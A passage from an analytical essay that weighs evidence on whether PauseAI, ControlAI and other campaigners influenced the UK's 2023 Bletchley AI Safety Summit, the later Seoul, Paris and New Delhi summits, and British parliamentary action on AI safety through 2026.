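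Hogarth is also a doubtful cause of the summit, because the government had already announced it when he became chair of the taskforce. His essay could have influenced Sunak, but his work in government could not have led to the decision. In the UK government's announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he praised Sunak's "bold vision" and looked forward to the summit, but did not explain how it had come about.

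### What happened on 24 May?

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the cabinet room. Three accounts of the meeting conflict.

That evening or shortly before, Downing Street and the executives jointly issued the earliest statement. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" and how countries might cooperate on safety. Sunak told them that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion. The statement does not mention a summit.

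TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after some polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME attributes this to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. It adds that Sunak invited the executives to the summit "which the U.K. was planning to host that November".

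The wording of the declaration, as TIME describes it, matches the extinction statement, but only a small circle could have read that statement on 24 May because it was published six days later. The story could still be true. Signatures are collected before a statement is published, so the executives might have already signed and Sunak's advisers might have heard about it. Alternatively, TIME's sources may have merged two memories, since they were recalling a conversation from about 20 months earlier and the statement was widely reported a week after it. Both explanations fit the known facts.

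The evidence for the invitation is weaker, because TIME does not give a source for it. The mention of November also looks like hindsight, because two weeks after the meeting the government was still saying only that the summit would take place "this autumn". Officials could have chosen a month without announcing it, but it seems more likely that the reporter, writing in 2025, used the date that was public by then.

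Sunak says he decided to call the summit after the three executives warned him about AI. He gave this account about 30 months after the summit, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's Brad Smith. He said the executives had told him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for new risks. The next day he told his team, "We need to do something about this." He wanted a dedicated meeting of world leaders, and he wanted the companies there too, because private firms rather than governments were building the technology. Some officials doubted that they could organise it in six months.

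Sunak had some reason to tell the story this way. He now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, he was talking to a Microsoft executive, and the story gives Anthropic's head a flattering role. It also makes the summit his own idea, conceived overnight. Most politicians would prefer that to having copied a proposal from twelve MEPs or given in to protesters.

Even so, parts of Sunak's account hold up. The government mentioned the Downing Street meeting in its June 2023 announcement, long before Sunak worked for any of these companies. Clifford also gave systems that surprised their makers a central place in his evidence to MPs, although he had worked for Sunak and may have learned the story from him. The six months are about right too, since the summit opened a little over five months after the meeting.

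The three accounts fit together best if Sunak talked to the executives on 24 May about bringing countries together, without a definite plan, and decided the next morning to hold a summit. TIME could then have reported a general conversation as a formal invitation. But Downing Street was already saying on 24 May that Britain should lead an international discussion, and officials rarely improvise such statements. Downing Street was probably considering some version of the idea before the executives arrived.

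If Sunak decided on 25 May, the protesters had six days to influence him after the first picket at Google DeepMind. If he was already planning a summit when he met the executives, the protesters had at most five days, and perhaps none. PauseAI's list also shows no protest in Britain between 24 May and the one in Parliament Square, so it records none during the fortnight when officials were turning the idea into an announcement.

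### Did well-placed advisers persuade him?

By September 2023 journalists and researchers were offering another explanation for the government's change of attitude. They pointed to a network of advisers with ties to effective altruism, and to Sunak's frequent contact with the heads of AI companies that also had ties to the movement. On this view, people inside or close to government moved extinction risk up the agenda. Critics feared that the companies would shape their own regulation, and that bias, loss of privacy and other present harms would get less attention.

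The explanation has some support. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student, was already advising the technology department before PauseAI's first protest. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes him as "a leading figure behind the AI Safety Summit". Clifford was helping with the taskforce by the spring, and he later encouraged people at an effective altruism conference to join the government or go there on secondment. Research groups with money from effective altruist donors had been briefing officials for years. All of them had regular access to people who drafted policy, which PauseAI lacked.

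But most of the evidence concerns what happened after the announcement. Hogarth was appointed later in June. In July, two research groups and people from the companies published a paper on regulating frontier models, and one of the groups presented it to Sunak's advisers. A member of that group was arranging a part-time secondment to the technology department in August, and the taskforce named its partner organisations in September. These people may well have influenced the summit's programme and the taskforce's work, but these events came too late to have caused Sunak's decision to hold the summit. UKTN also does not say that Rajkumar proposed the summit. An official can be a leading figure behind an event by doing most of the work after a minister has asked for it.

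Some of the links are also weak. Rajkumar's was that his doctoral supervisor had a grant from a funder associated with effective altruism. The government disputed that the movement had influenced its policy, and a spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core movement, though the government had an interest in denying a connection.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who does identify as an effective altruist, made a better objection. His colleagues had petitioned the government about existential risks for years, and he thought the world had become worse but doubted that their lobbying had improved. Lobbying that had changed little cannot by itself explain why the government suddenly paid attention in spring 2023. It could still explain what the government did with that attention, because these groups had arguments, contacts and draft proposals ready when GPT-4 opened a policy window,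 whereas PauseAI had existed for about a month.

### Why Britain, and why 7 June?

Alarm about AI does not explain why Britain in particular called a summit, since American and European leaders had seen the same models and the same letters. Sunak also wanted an international role for his country. According to The Guardian at the time, he was trying to make Britain the "natural hub" for efforts to regulate AI worldwide, as a bridge between the United States and China and an alternative to what some saw as the EU's heavy-handed approach.

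The government was open about this. Its announcement said that Britain ranked third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China, that the sector employed 50,000 people, and that leaving the EU let Britain act faster. Much of the rest seems aimed at investors. Palantir, an American data company, was making Britain its European headquarters for AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London. On 12 June Sunak was due to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

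Clifford thought Google DeepMind's presence in London had mattered a great deal, because it gave British politicians easy access to Hassabis and his colleagues. He also recalled Sunak's view that Britain was small and nimble enough to do what other AI powers could not. Sunak had worked in California and says he had been thinking about AI since he took office in the autumn of 2022.

Sunak's trip to Washington explains the date of the announcement without any need for a protest. The government announced the summit on 7 June, as Sunak was visiting Biden, and said he would use the visit to press for an international framework on AI safety. A global AI summit without the United States would have been a failure. In the podcast, Sunak recalled that Biden had called Britain a great place for the first summit and promised to send his vice-president. A prime minister who decided on 25 May and was due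 at the White House in early June would naturally wait for that visit.

### How well does PauseAI's claim hold up?

The timing only just allows for the claim that protest led to the summit. If Sunak remembers correctly, the London pickets and the Brussels protest came only days before his decision. A protest asking him for a summit before he had decided on one would have been PauseAI's strongest evidence, but the group held none.

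Nobody has published an email, briefing, diary entry or press summary showing that Sunak or his advisers knew of the May protests. They may have known, since people in Downing Street read Politico and the protests were only a few miles away. Freedom of information requests for messages that officials sent between 19 May and 7 June could still uncover such a record. For now, the possible channels of contact, through Google DeepMind's staff, the conference or Altman, are speculation.

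Sunak and Clifford did not mention protesters when they explained the decision, and neither did the government in its announcement, but this is only weak evidence that protest had no influence. PauseAI's press release of 8 June is more informative. PauseAI had just got what it had set out to get, and had good reason to claim a victory. Instead it reported the summit as news, asked Sunak to give a pause priority there, and complained that autumn might be too late. It also noted that the executives he had been talking to favoured a different approach. One protester quoted in the release suggests that Britain could take the lead "by organising a global summit to pause AI", which sounds as if it was written before the announcement and left in. The campaigners seem to have been about to ask for a summit when they learned that Britain would hold one.

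Other causes explain the decision well enough without the protests. GPT-4 had made the subject urgent, AI executives had warned Sunak about it in person, his ambition for Britain gave him a motive, and his visit to Washington gave him an occasion to announce the summit. These causes are hard to rank because nearly all the evidence for doing so comes from Sunak or people who worked for him. But the record from May and June 2023 contains some trace of each of them and no trace of the protests.

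A shared cause also helps explain why the dates are so close. Meindertsma started mobilising people because of ChatGPT, and Sunak was responding to the same wave of new models and warnings, so both were likely to act that spring.

Other governments offer a rough comparison for what Britain would have done without PauseAI. In May, PauseAI protested in San Francisco and in Brussels, where it named the EU as the body that should organise a summit. Neither the United States nor the EU called one that summer. Britain did, before PauseAI had asked it to. The comparison is limited, because the EU was busy with its AI Act and three places are a very small sample. Still, if a protest by five people could produce a summit, we would expect the EU to have called one.

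PauseAI's protests almost certainly did not lead Britain to call the summit. As a matter of judgement, the chance that Britain would not have held a summit without them is about 1%. The chance that they had some smaller effect, such as persuading an adviser that the public was becoming uneasy, might be 5 or 10%. A Downing Street note from May 2023 could raise both figures considerably, but the fact that the announcement came within three weeks of the protests should not.

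It is easier to defend the broader claim that public warnings helped make the danger from AI a respectable subject for a prime minister. The FLI letter, Hogarth's essay and the extinction statement probably all contributed, and the MEPs' letter shows that the pause letter reached politicians elsewhere in Europe. Confidence in their influence should be moderate, because nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the AI models that prompted them. Campaigners who wanted a pause can take some credit for the change, but most of it belongs to people who wrote or signed letters, several of whom ran the companies that PauseAI was picketing.

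## Did campaigners change what the AI summits discussed?

Campaigners probably changed very little of what governments discussed at the AI summits. The British government chose the subject of the first summit, at Bletchley Park, before PauseAI held its international protest. After that, each host gave safety a smaller share of the programme, even as PauseAI protested in more places. The campaigners most likely to have influenced a summit were the unions and human rights groups that wanted ministers at Bletchley to talk less about extinction.

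### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On 4 September 2023, Britain published five objectives for the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Governments would try to agree on the risks of frontier AI, how to work together, what companies should do and shared research, and they would show what safe AI could do for people. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, narrowed the focus to two kinds of risk, misuse (for example, by someone seeking help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. PauseAI worried about both, but the government did not list a halt to development among its objectives.

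PauseAI's best-timed attempt to affect that list was its protest of 8 June, when it asked Sunak to prioritise a pause at the summit. Its bigger effort came on 21 October, with protests announced in eight countries. PauseAI expected them to be the largest yet for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". A participant at one site put the turnout there at 30 to 40. Two days before these protests, Fortune (2023) had reported that Sunak's administration was close to a final version of the summit's main text, and the draft already had passages on safety testing and the particular dangers of frontier models.

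The campaign wanted governments to regulate AI, and restrict the hardware for it, before companies started training a model, because a dangerous ability is hard to contain once it exists. It also asked the summit's guests to put safety before economic growth. For a second protest, at Bletchley on 1 November, PauseAI (2023) called for "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier research. Sunak's representative Clifford had already said that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting. PauseAI (2023) quoted both remarks in its press release for 21 October. The organisers therefore knew of the demand, whether from PauseAI or from the Future of Life Institute's much better known letter, and had decided against it.

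Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, described "a small coterie" of PauseAI protesters outside the front gate. Rowley (2023), reporting for a London local paper in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, found road blocks, high metal fences and police on foot, bicycles and horses, and could not get close enough to see the grass. Many delegates could have attended without noticing the protest.

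The idea of a pause did come up inside the summit. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who then ran the AI company Inflection, told reporters he was against pausing at that point. But he did not rule it out, and thought the industry would have to consider the question very seriously within about five years. The March letter is a more likely reason the idea came up than the protesters at the gate.

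Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that AI posed short-term and longer-term risks, including problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and promised to work together on them, but nobody tried to agree on enforceable rules. Sunak announced that his AI taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), to test frontier models. Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Some companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, though Perrigo pointed out that the three leading companies had already promised in June to give Britain early access.

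The discussion came closest to PauseAI's position in a list of "more ambitious policies" that participants left for later summits. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until developers proved them safe, so each model would have to pass checks before anyone could use it. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. PauseAI would require proof of safety before training starts, but the principle is similar. The government did not record who made these suggestions, so nobody can trace them to a campaign.

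Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He found the participants politely but fundamentally divided between people who feared extinction, people who saw mostly benefits, and a middle group, including Martin himself, who thought the risks were real but manageable. Fear of extinction dominated some discussions. Martin credited Stuart Russell with making that case eloquently before the summit, and did not mention the protesters.

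Electoral pressure probably had little influence too. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* says voters were unlikely to notice the event much, and suggests that Sunak may have been thinking of his legacy.

### Did ControlAI keep a phrase out of the declaration?

ControlAI makes a more specific claim about Bletchley than PauseAI does. It started in October 2023 to oppose "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies said in advance which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. Until a model showed those abilities, the company could keep building more powerful ones. ControlAI thought these policies sounded cautious but set no real limits. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists as achievements that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies, and that Sunak would not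 use the term even when asked about it.

It had the most visible advertising of the groups that wanted a halt. A hired truck circled Parliament Square playing a video in which Sam Altman and a well-known safety researcher described how badly AI could go. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) ran only a few billboards and promoted a petition with 48 signatures for a worldwide moratorium.

ControlAI also paid for a YouGov poll, which it published a week before the summit. In ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 78% of respondents supported a global watchdog for AI and 60% an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. Respondents also favoured slowing the growth of AI's abilities, by 57% to 24%.

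A minister had reasons to be cautious about these figures. Respondents supported every regulation the poll offered, including compulsory registration of large training runs, which few can have thought about before. People tend to approve of safeguards that a pollster suggests. Two thirds agreed that AI was an important issue for public policy, but ControlAI didn't report how they ranked it against health or the cost of living, so the poll is weak evidence that they considered it a priority. YouGov also ran the poll late, on 18 and 19 October, when the draft communiqué was nearly done.

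The government's publications weaken ControlAI's claim of success. On 27 October, five days before the summit, the government recommended "responsible capability scaling" to companies in a paper meant to inform the discussions at Bletchley, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Seven companies published their safety policies the same day, at the request of Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Even if ControlAI kept the words out of the declaration, participants at the summit welcomed the paper recommending the practice it objected to and pressed developers to publish more safety policies.

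Even the narrower claim lacks the evidence it needs, which is an earlier draft containing the phrase and some sign of why officials removed it. They might have left out the companies' jargon anyway, because the text had to suit 28 countries. ControlAI also takes credit for a speech in which Sunak recognised extinction as a major risk, but he had been discussing existential threats with AI executives since May, five months before ControlAI existed.

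### The campaigners who wanted present harms discussed

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and experts complained to Sunak that the summit was about the wrong things. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their case. The complaint's organisers were the Open Rights Group; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions have about 5.5 million members; and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation also signed.

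They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that employers were already using algorithms to fire people, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces were relying on discredited predictions of crime. They wanted the people exposed to these harms to take part as equals. The letter got far more attention than the protests, including coverage on the BBC's evening news.

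In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, objected to a government backing concern about catastrophic risks when that concern already had rich and well-connected advocates. He did not object to work on the risks themselves. Technology companies had spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a year, whereas one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent roughly €2 million a year on advocacy. Marsh thought governments should have acted as a counterweight.

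Donelan defended the summit's focus by saying that nobody else had done in-depth international work solely on frontier AI. The government said that bias, misinformation and job losses also mattered, but were best handled by other international bodies and each country's own policies. This division of labour is sensible if those other bodies get comparable attention, but the letter's signatories evidently doubted that they would.

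These groups may have had some effect. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Perrigo that the summit's scope seemed to have shifted late to include nearer-term risks. Kak had no motive to flatter the government, and said in the same interview that the industry had captured the whole conversation. The chair's summary supports Kak's observation. According to the summary, participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

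The letter itself probably came too late to cause the shift. Sunak had already said in a speech on 26 October that work on the frontier should go alongside action on immediate harms. Some of the same groups could have made the point to officials earlier, since Donelan had held a roundtable with civil society organisations that autumn. But the American government was pressing for the same thing with much more leverage. Kamala Harris, the vice-president, told reporters that part of the American role had been to require some appreciation of "the full spectrum of risk". If the draft of 19 October were available, comparing it with the final declaration would at least show whether the passages on present harms were added before or after the groups went public. There is roughly a one in three chance that these groups noticeably changed what ministers discussed, and perhaps a one in twenty chance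 that the protesters who wanted a pause did.

### Seoul, May 2024

PauseAI wanted ministers to attend the second summit, since some were not planning to, and to start negotiating a treaty. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported that PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries on 13 May, eight days before the summit opened. About 20 of them stood outside the technology department in London. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, counted about a dozen outside OpenAI's headquarters, some with signs urging its engineers to quit. If those numbers were typical, a few hundred people at most took part worldwide.

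South Korea and Britain co-hosted the meeting and invited the same governments as before, but the agenda was broader. Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president, said in his opening speech that the meeting would extend the discussion to "innovation and inclusivity". *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says there is some merit in the complaint that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. Attendance also fell, though the hosts had always billed the meeting as a "mini summit", with the leaders' session online.

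The most important result still concerned safety. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised that before the next summit it would publish a framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks and which risks it would treat as intolerable. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. More companies joined later.

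That last promise is a kind of pause, because a company that kept it would stop when its model became too dangerous. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it, and a rival with a higher threshold can carry on. PauseAI was unimpressed and said that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments.

The origins of the commitments are fairly clear. Donelan asked companies for their safety policies in September 2023, seven companies published policies that October, participants at Bletchley asked for more, and sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to provide them. Each step followed from the one before without the need for a protest. PauseAI described the promised frameworks as responsible scaling policies, so two governments had encouraged the companies to adopt policies that ControlAI had campaigned against. The commitments were still useful to campaigners,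 who later accused Google of breaking them over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as an AI that could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the summit in France. China took part in person but is not listed as a signatory, although it had signed at Bletchley.

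### From San Francisco to Paris

In November 2024 the American government brought together in San Francisco the AI safety institutes that several countries had set up since Bletchley. PauseAI had not expected the meeting. On 21 November, its second and last day, some of the group's London supporters demonstrated to ask the British government to "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". *PauseAI London Protest*, Baird's listing for the event, listed ten people as going. The institutes are technical bodies that had met to share knowledge about testing, and they could not have negotiated a treaty.

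France had planned to hold the next full summit that month but postponed it to February 2025. It also renamed the event the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "Safety" used in Bletchley's title. CSIS reported soon after the Seoul summit that safety would be only one of five topics. According to PauseAI, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared fears about AI to those about the Y2K bug, the date problem that people had expected to crash computers in 2000.

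PauseAI protested between 7 and 11 February to ask that safety be the focus of the summit, as it had been fifteen months earlier. In *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, PauseAI NYC expected 17 other protests in cities around the world. PauseAI described the protests as larger overall than those of May 2024, newly including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But in London, Jones, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, counted around 20 people in Parliament Square, about as many as had protested before the Seoul summit.

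The London organisers were angry with the French government, which they said had "caved to lobbying pressure" and would not discuss extinction. Baird and Miller, in *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, asked the British government to be braver. By this time the protesters had gone from asking for a treaty to asking for the summits to discuss extinction again.

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, according to the encyclopaedia entry *AI Action Summit*, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* described the purpose as sustainable AI that worked "for collective progress and in the public interest". Sixty countries signed a declaration. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) quotes the declaration's aim of making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy",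 which lists safety as one of seven qualities.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, but this alone is weak evidence of their attitude to safety, because the declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Their later actions are clearer evidence. Britain renamed its AISI the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* treats the refusal and the renaming as a single shift away from safety, in which Britain followed the new American priorities. The two governments also proposed renaming the international network of institutes, but the other members would not agree.

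The groups that had wanted the summits to discuss present harms were also unhappy with Paris. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that had signed the 2023 letter, complained in *AI Summit* (2025) of "a flurry of investment announcements" and a shift towards deregulation. The two sets of campaigners had seemed to be competing for a place on the agenda in 2023, but in Paris both lost ground to efforts to attract investment.

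### New Delhi and the Paris Call

India co-chaired the Paris summit with France and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. One of the summit's seven themes was safe and trusted AI. Twelve PauseAI chapters took part in an email campaign over the summit. Emails, like signatures on an online petition, are a weak sign of how much people care.

On the last day of the same month, about 300 people marched through London in PauseAI's largest protest up to then. They wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called such statements the first step towards binding international regulation. The protest was unrelated to the New Delhi summit. The campaign had first appealed to governments instead of companies, and now it was asking companies to make it easier for governments to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want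 to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the marchers that they came with different concerns, from safety to labour and art, and had all concluded that AI should slow down.

| Summit | Protest activity | Place of safety on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Protests announced in 8 countries on 21 October; a small group at the gate on 1 November | The subject of the whole summit |
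| Seoul, May 2024 | 13 countries; about 20 people in London and a dozen in San Francisco | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 18 protests planned; around 20 people in London | One of five tracks, and no longer in the title |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Emails from 12 PauseAI chapters | One of seven themes |

The word "safety" returned in November 2026, outside the series of summits. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron signed 21 months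 after his government had dropped the word from its summit. AI became far more capable in between, which could explain the change even if campaigners had no influence.

### Why did safety lose ground while protest grew?

Nothing suggests that the protests drove safety off the agenda. They were too small to provoke a backlash, and they grew less steadily than the number of countries implies. About 20 people protested in London before the Seoul summit and about 20 before the Paris summit. Hundreds turned out in 2026, but they had a different target. Safety's decline on the agenda therefore needs another explanation.

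The hosts' aims explain most of the changes in the summits' agenda. Each change came with a change of host, and the new host had announced the new priorities as its own. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety. Yoon wanted innovation and inclusivity. Macron spoke in 2024 of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and CSIS correctly guessed that these would matter more than safety in Paris. Pilain's *Paris AI Summit*, a law firm's briefing, describes the event as a platform for announcing major new investments in France. The Seoul summit also supports this explanation, because Britain was still a co-host and the main agreements were still about safety.

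The change in American policy came too late to explain the Paris agenda. France had renamed its summit and cut safety to one topic in five by mid-2024, when Joe Biden was still president. His administration organised the San Francisco meeting on AI safety that November. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. His government's policy does help to explain the refusal to sign at the end of the summit, and the renamed institutes and weaker support for the international network that followed. It may also have made it harder for later hosts to put safety first, because a safety agreement without the country with most of the leading companies would be worth much less.

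Industrial competition is harder to test, because it was there from the start. On the eve of Bletchley, at a reception at Google DeepMind, Donelan told technology leaders that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Competition was present at every summit, so its presence cannot by itself explain why safety dominated the first and not the third, but it could have grown stronger. Governments had more money at stake by 2025, and France had a national champion, Mistral AI, with no real equivalent in Britain in 2023. The London protesters believed that lobbying had changed the French agenda. They offered no evidence in their listing, but records of meetings between companies and Macron's office in early 2024 could confirm or refute their claim.

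These explanations partly overlap, since competition is one reason a host would want investment more than safety. Most plausibly, competition shaped France's priorities, France set the agenda to match them, and the new American government made the outcome worse for safety than the agenda alone would have.

Counting themes also exaggerates the decline, because some of the work that Bletchley started no longer needed a summit. Bengio's report came out in early 2025 with about 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by thirty countries, and the institutes were running joint tests of models. Officials may spend more time on a subject even as a prime minister loses interest in it. This was little comfort to PauseAI, though, because only governments can agree to stop the building of models.

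### Might safety have lost more without the campaigners?

PauseAI's defenders could accept all this and still argue that pressure slowed the decline. France kept a safety track when it could have dropped the subject, and its declaration kept the words "safe" and "secure". Perhaps officials who wanted safety on the programme found it useful to point to public concern.

This is possible, but other commitments were already keeping safety on the agenda. Ministers had agreed in Seoul to have proposals on severe risks ready before the French summit. Companies had promised to publish their frameworks by then, and Bengio's report was also due. If the host had left safety out altogether, the summit would have had no place for work that 27 governments had requested. These commitments fit the timing better than pressure from protests does. The safety track was in the plan by mid-2024, and safety's share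 of the agenda does not seem to have changed between then and February 2025, despite campaigners' efforts during those months.

French planning documents would be the best evidence. If a draft from late 2024 had no safety track, or a much weaker one, and officials restored it after letters or protests, the argument would be much stronger. Testimony from Bouverot's staff would also help. Researchers could compare delegations too. If governments that had faced active PauseAI chapters asked for more on safety than similar governments that had not, that would suggest influence, even though the host kept control of the programme. This comparison would need care, because chapters are more likely to form in countries where people already worry about AI.

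Without evidence of this kind, there is perhaps a 3 to 5% chance that protests kept safety noticeably higher on the Paris agenda than it would otherwise have been. The chance would be far higher for everyone who pressed for safety combined, including the scientists who wrote the report and the officials who ran the institutes.

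## What have campaigners achieved in Britain since the summit?

Campaigners have had more success with British MPs and peers than with the hosts of the AI summits. Since 2025 they have helped bring AI safety before Parliament several times, and one of their letters may have helped persuade Google to let the government test a model before release. They have not won a new law or government support for a pause. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for humans to keep control of AI, nine days after PauseAI's largest march, but most of the evidence suggests he was responding to officials, AI companies and a cyberattack.

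### The letter to Google DeepMind

On 30 June 2025 about 60 people protested at Google DeepMind in London under the slogan "AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops". They accused Google of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without keeping the promises on risk assessment it had made in Seoul. PauseAI had held a training conference in London that month for about 60 volunteers from around the world. Many of the protesters may have been delegates, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many Londoners were worried.

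In August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which 63 politicians signed. TIME broke the story and established that Google had not given AISI, the government's testing body, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

*One year of PauseAI UK* introduces this fact with the word "notably" but does not claim credit for it. An automated summary posted under the review said, less carefully, that the author attributed the access at least partly to the letter.

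The claim passes the easier tests of influence, because the letter came before the change, went to the head of Google and concerned the same promises. Google also had an obvious reason to avoid a second round of headlines about breaking those promises.

But there are other explanations. AISI's staff wanted early access whether or not anyone protested, and the EU's rules for the most powerful models began to apply that same August. If Google had normally given AISI early access, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse, and Google might have returned to its usual practice anyway. Messages between Google and AISI from that autumn could settle the question. Without them, there is perhaps a one in four chance that the letter changed what Google did. Even so, the early access is the best candidate for a concrete result of PauseAI's work in Britain, although early testing is much less than a halt to training.

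### Speeches, briefings and bills

The letter also gave PauseAI UK a list of friendly politicians. In October 2025 the group screened a documentary in Parliament about a failed Californian AI safety bill, to show MPs and peers what a British law might contain and how hard the industry might fight it. In December it helped bring about a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on laws. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter to Hassabis took part.

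Going by PauseAI UK's account, the debate might not have happened without the group. No such link exists for any of the summits. However, some of the words in those speeches came from the campaign, so the speeches were weaker evidence of MPs' views than a minister might have assumed from the number of speakers.

ControlAI works in much the same way but has far more money. Its staff ask the politicians they brief to support a public statement. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That total included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so ControlAI's support at Westminster was smaller.

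ControlAI's influence on what politicians say is easy to document. On 8 January 2026 a peer opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the peer called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare the speech. The speech also cited a recent warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control.

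Politicians can oppose superintelligence without opposing AI in general, which probably makes ControlAI's case easier to accept. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on the Labour-supporting website LabourList, praised investment in AI infrastructure and called for AI tools throughout the economy. It objected only to systems designed to outcompete people at most valuable work. PauseAI's demand covers the training of more powerful general models, so a Labour MP would find it harder to reconcile with the government's plans for growth.

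On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said it did not support this one.

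Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill in a letter to Burnham that ControlAI published. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They are hard to dismiss, but former ministers can speak freely because they no longer have government jobs to lose. The signatories made up only about one in twenty of all MPs and peers.

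The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. This request may have mattered more than the first. Later that month he told the Labour Party conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during the presidency and develop a "new global code".

The order of events is more consistent with ControlAI having had influence than anything in the history of the summits. The politicians wrote to Burnham asking for a particular step, and within weeks he announced something like it. But he needed a theme for the G20 anyway, and AI was already in the news. He also promised a code that would capture AI's benefits as well as address its risks, whereas the politicians had asked for help in stopping superintelligence. A draft of Britain's G20 priorities from August would show whether AI was already at the top.

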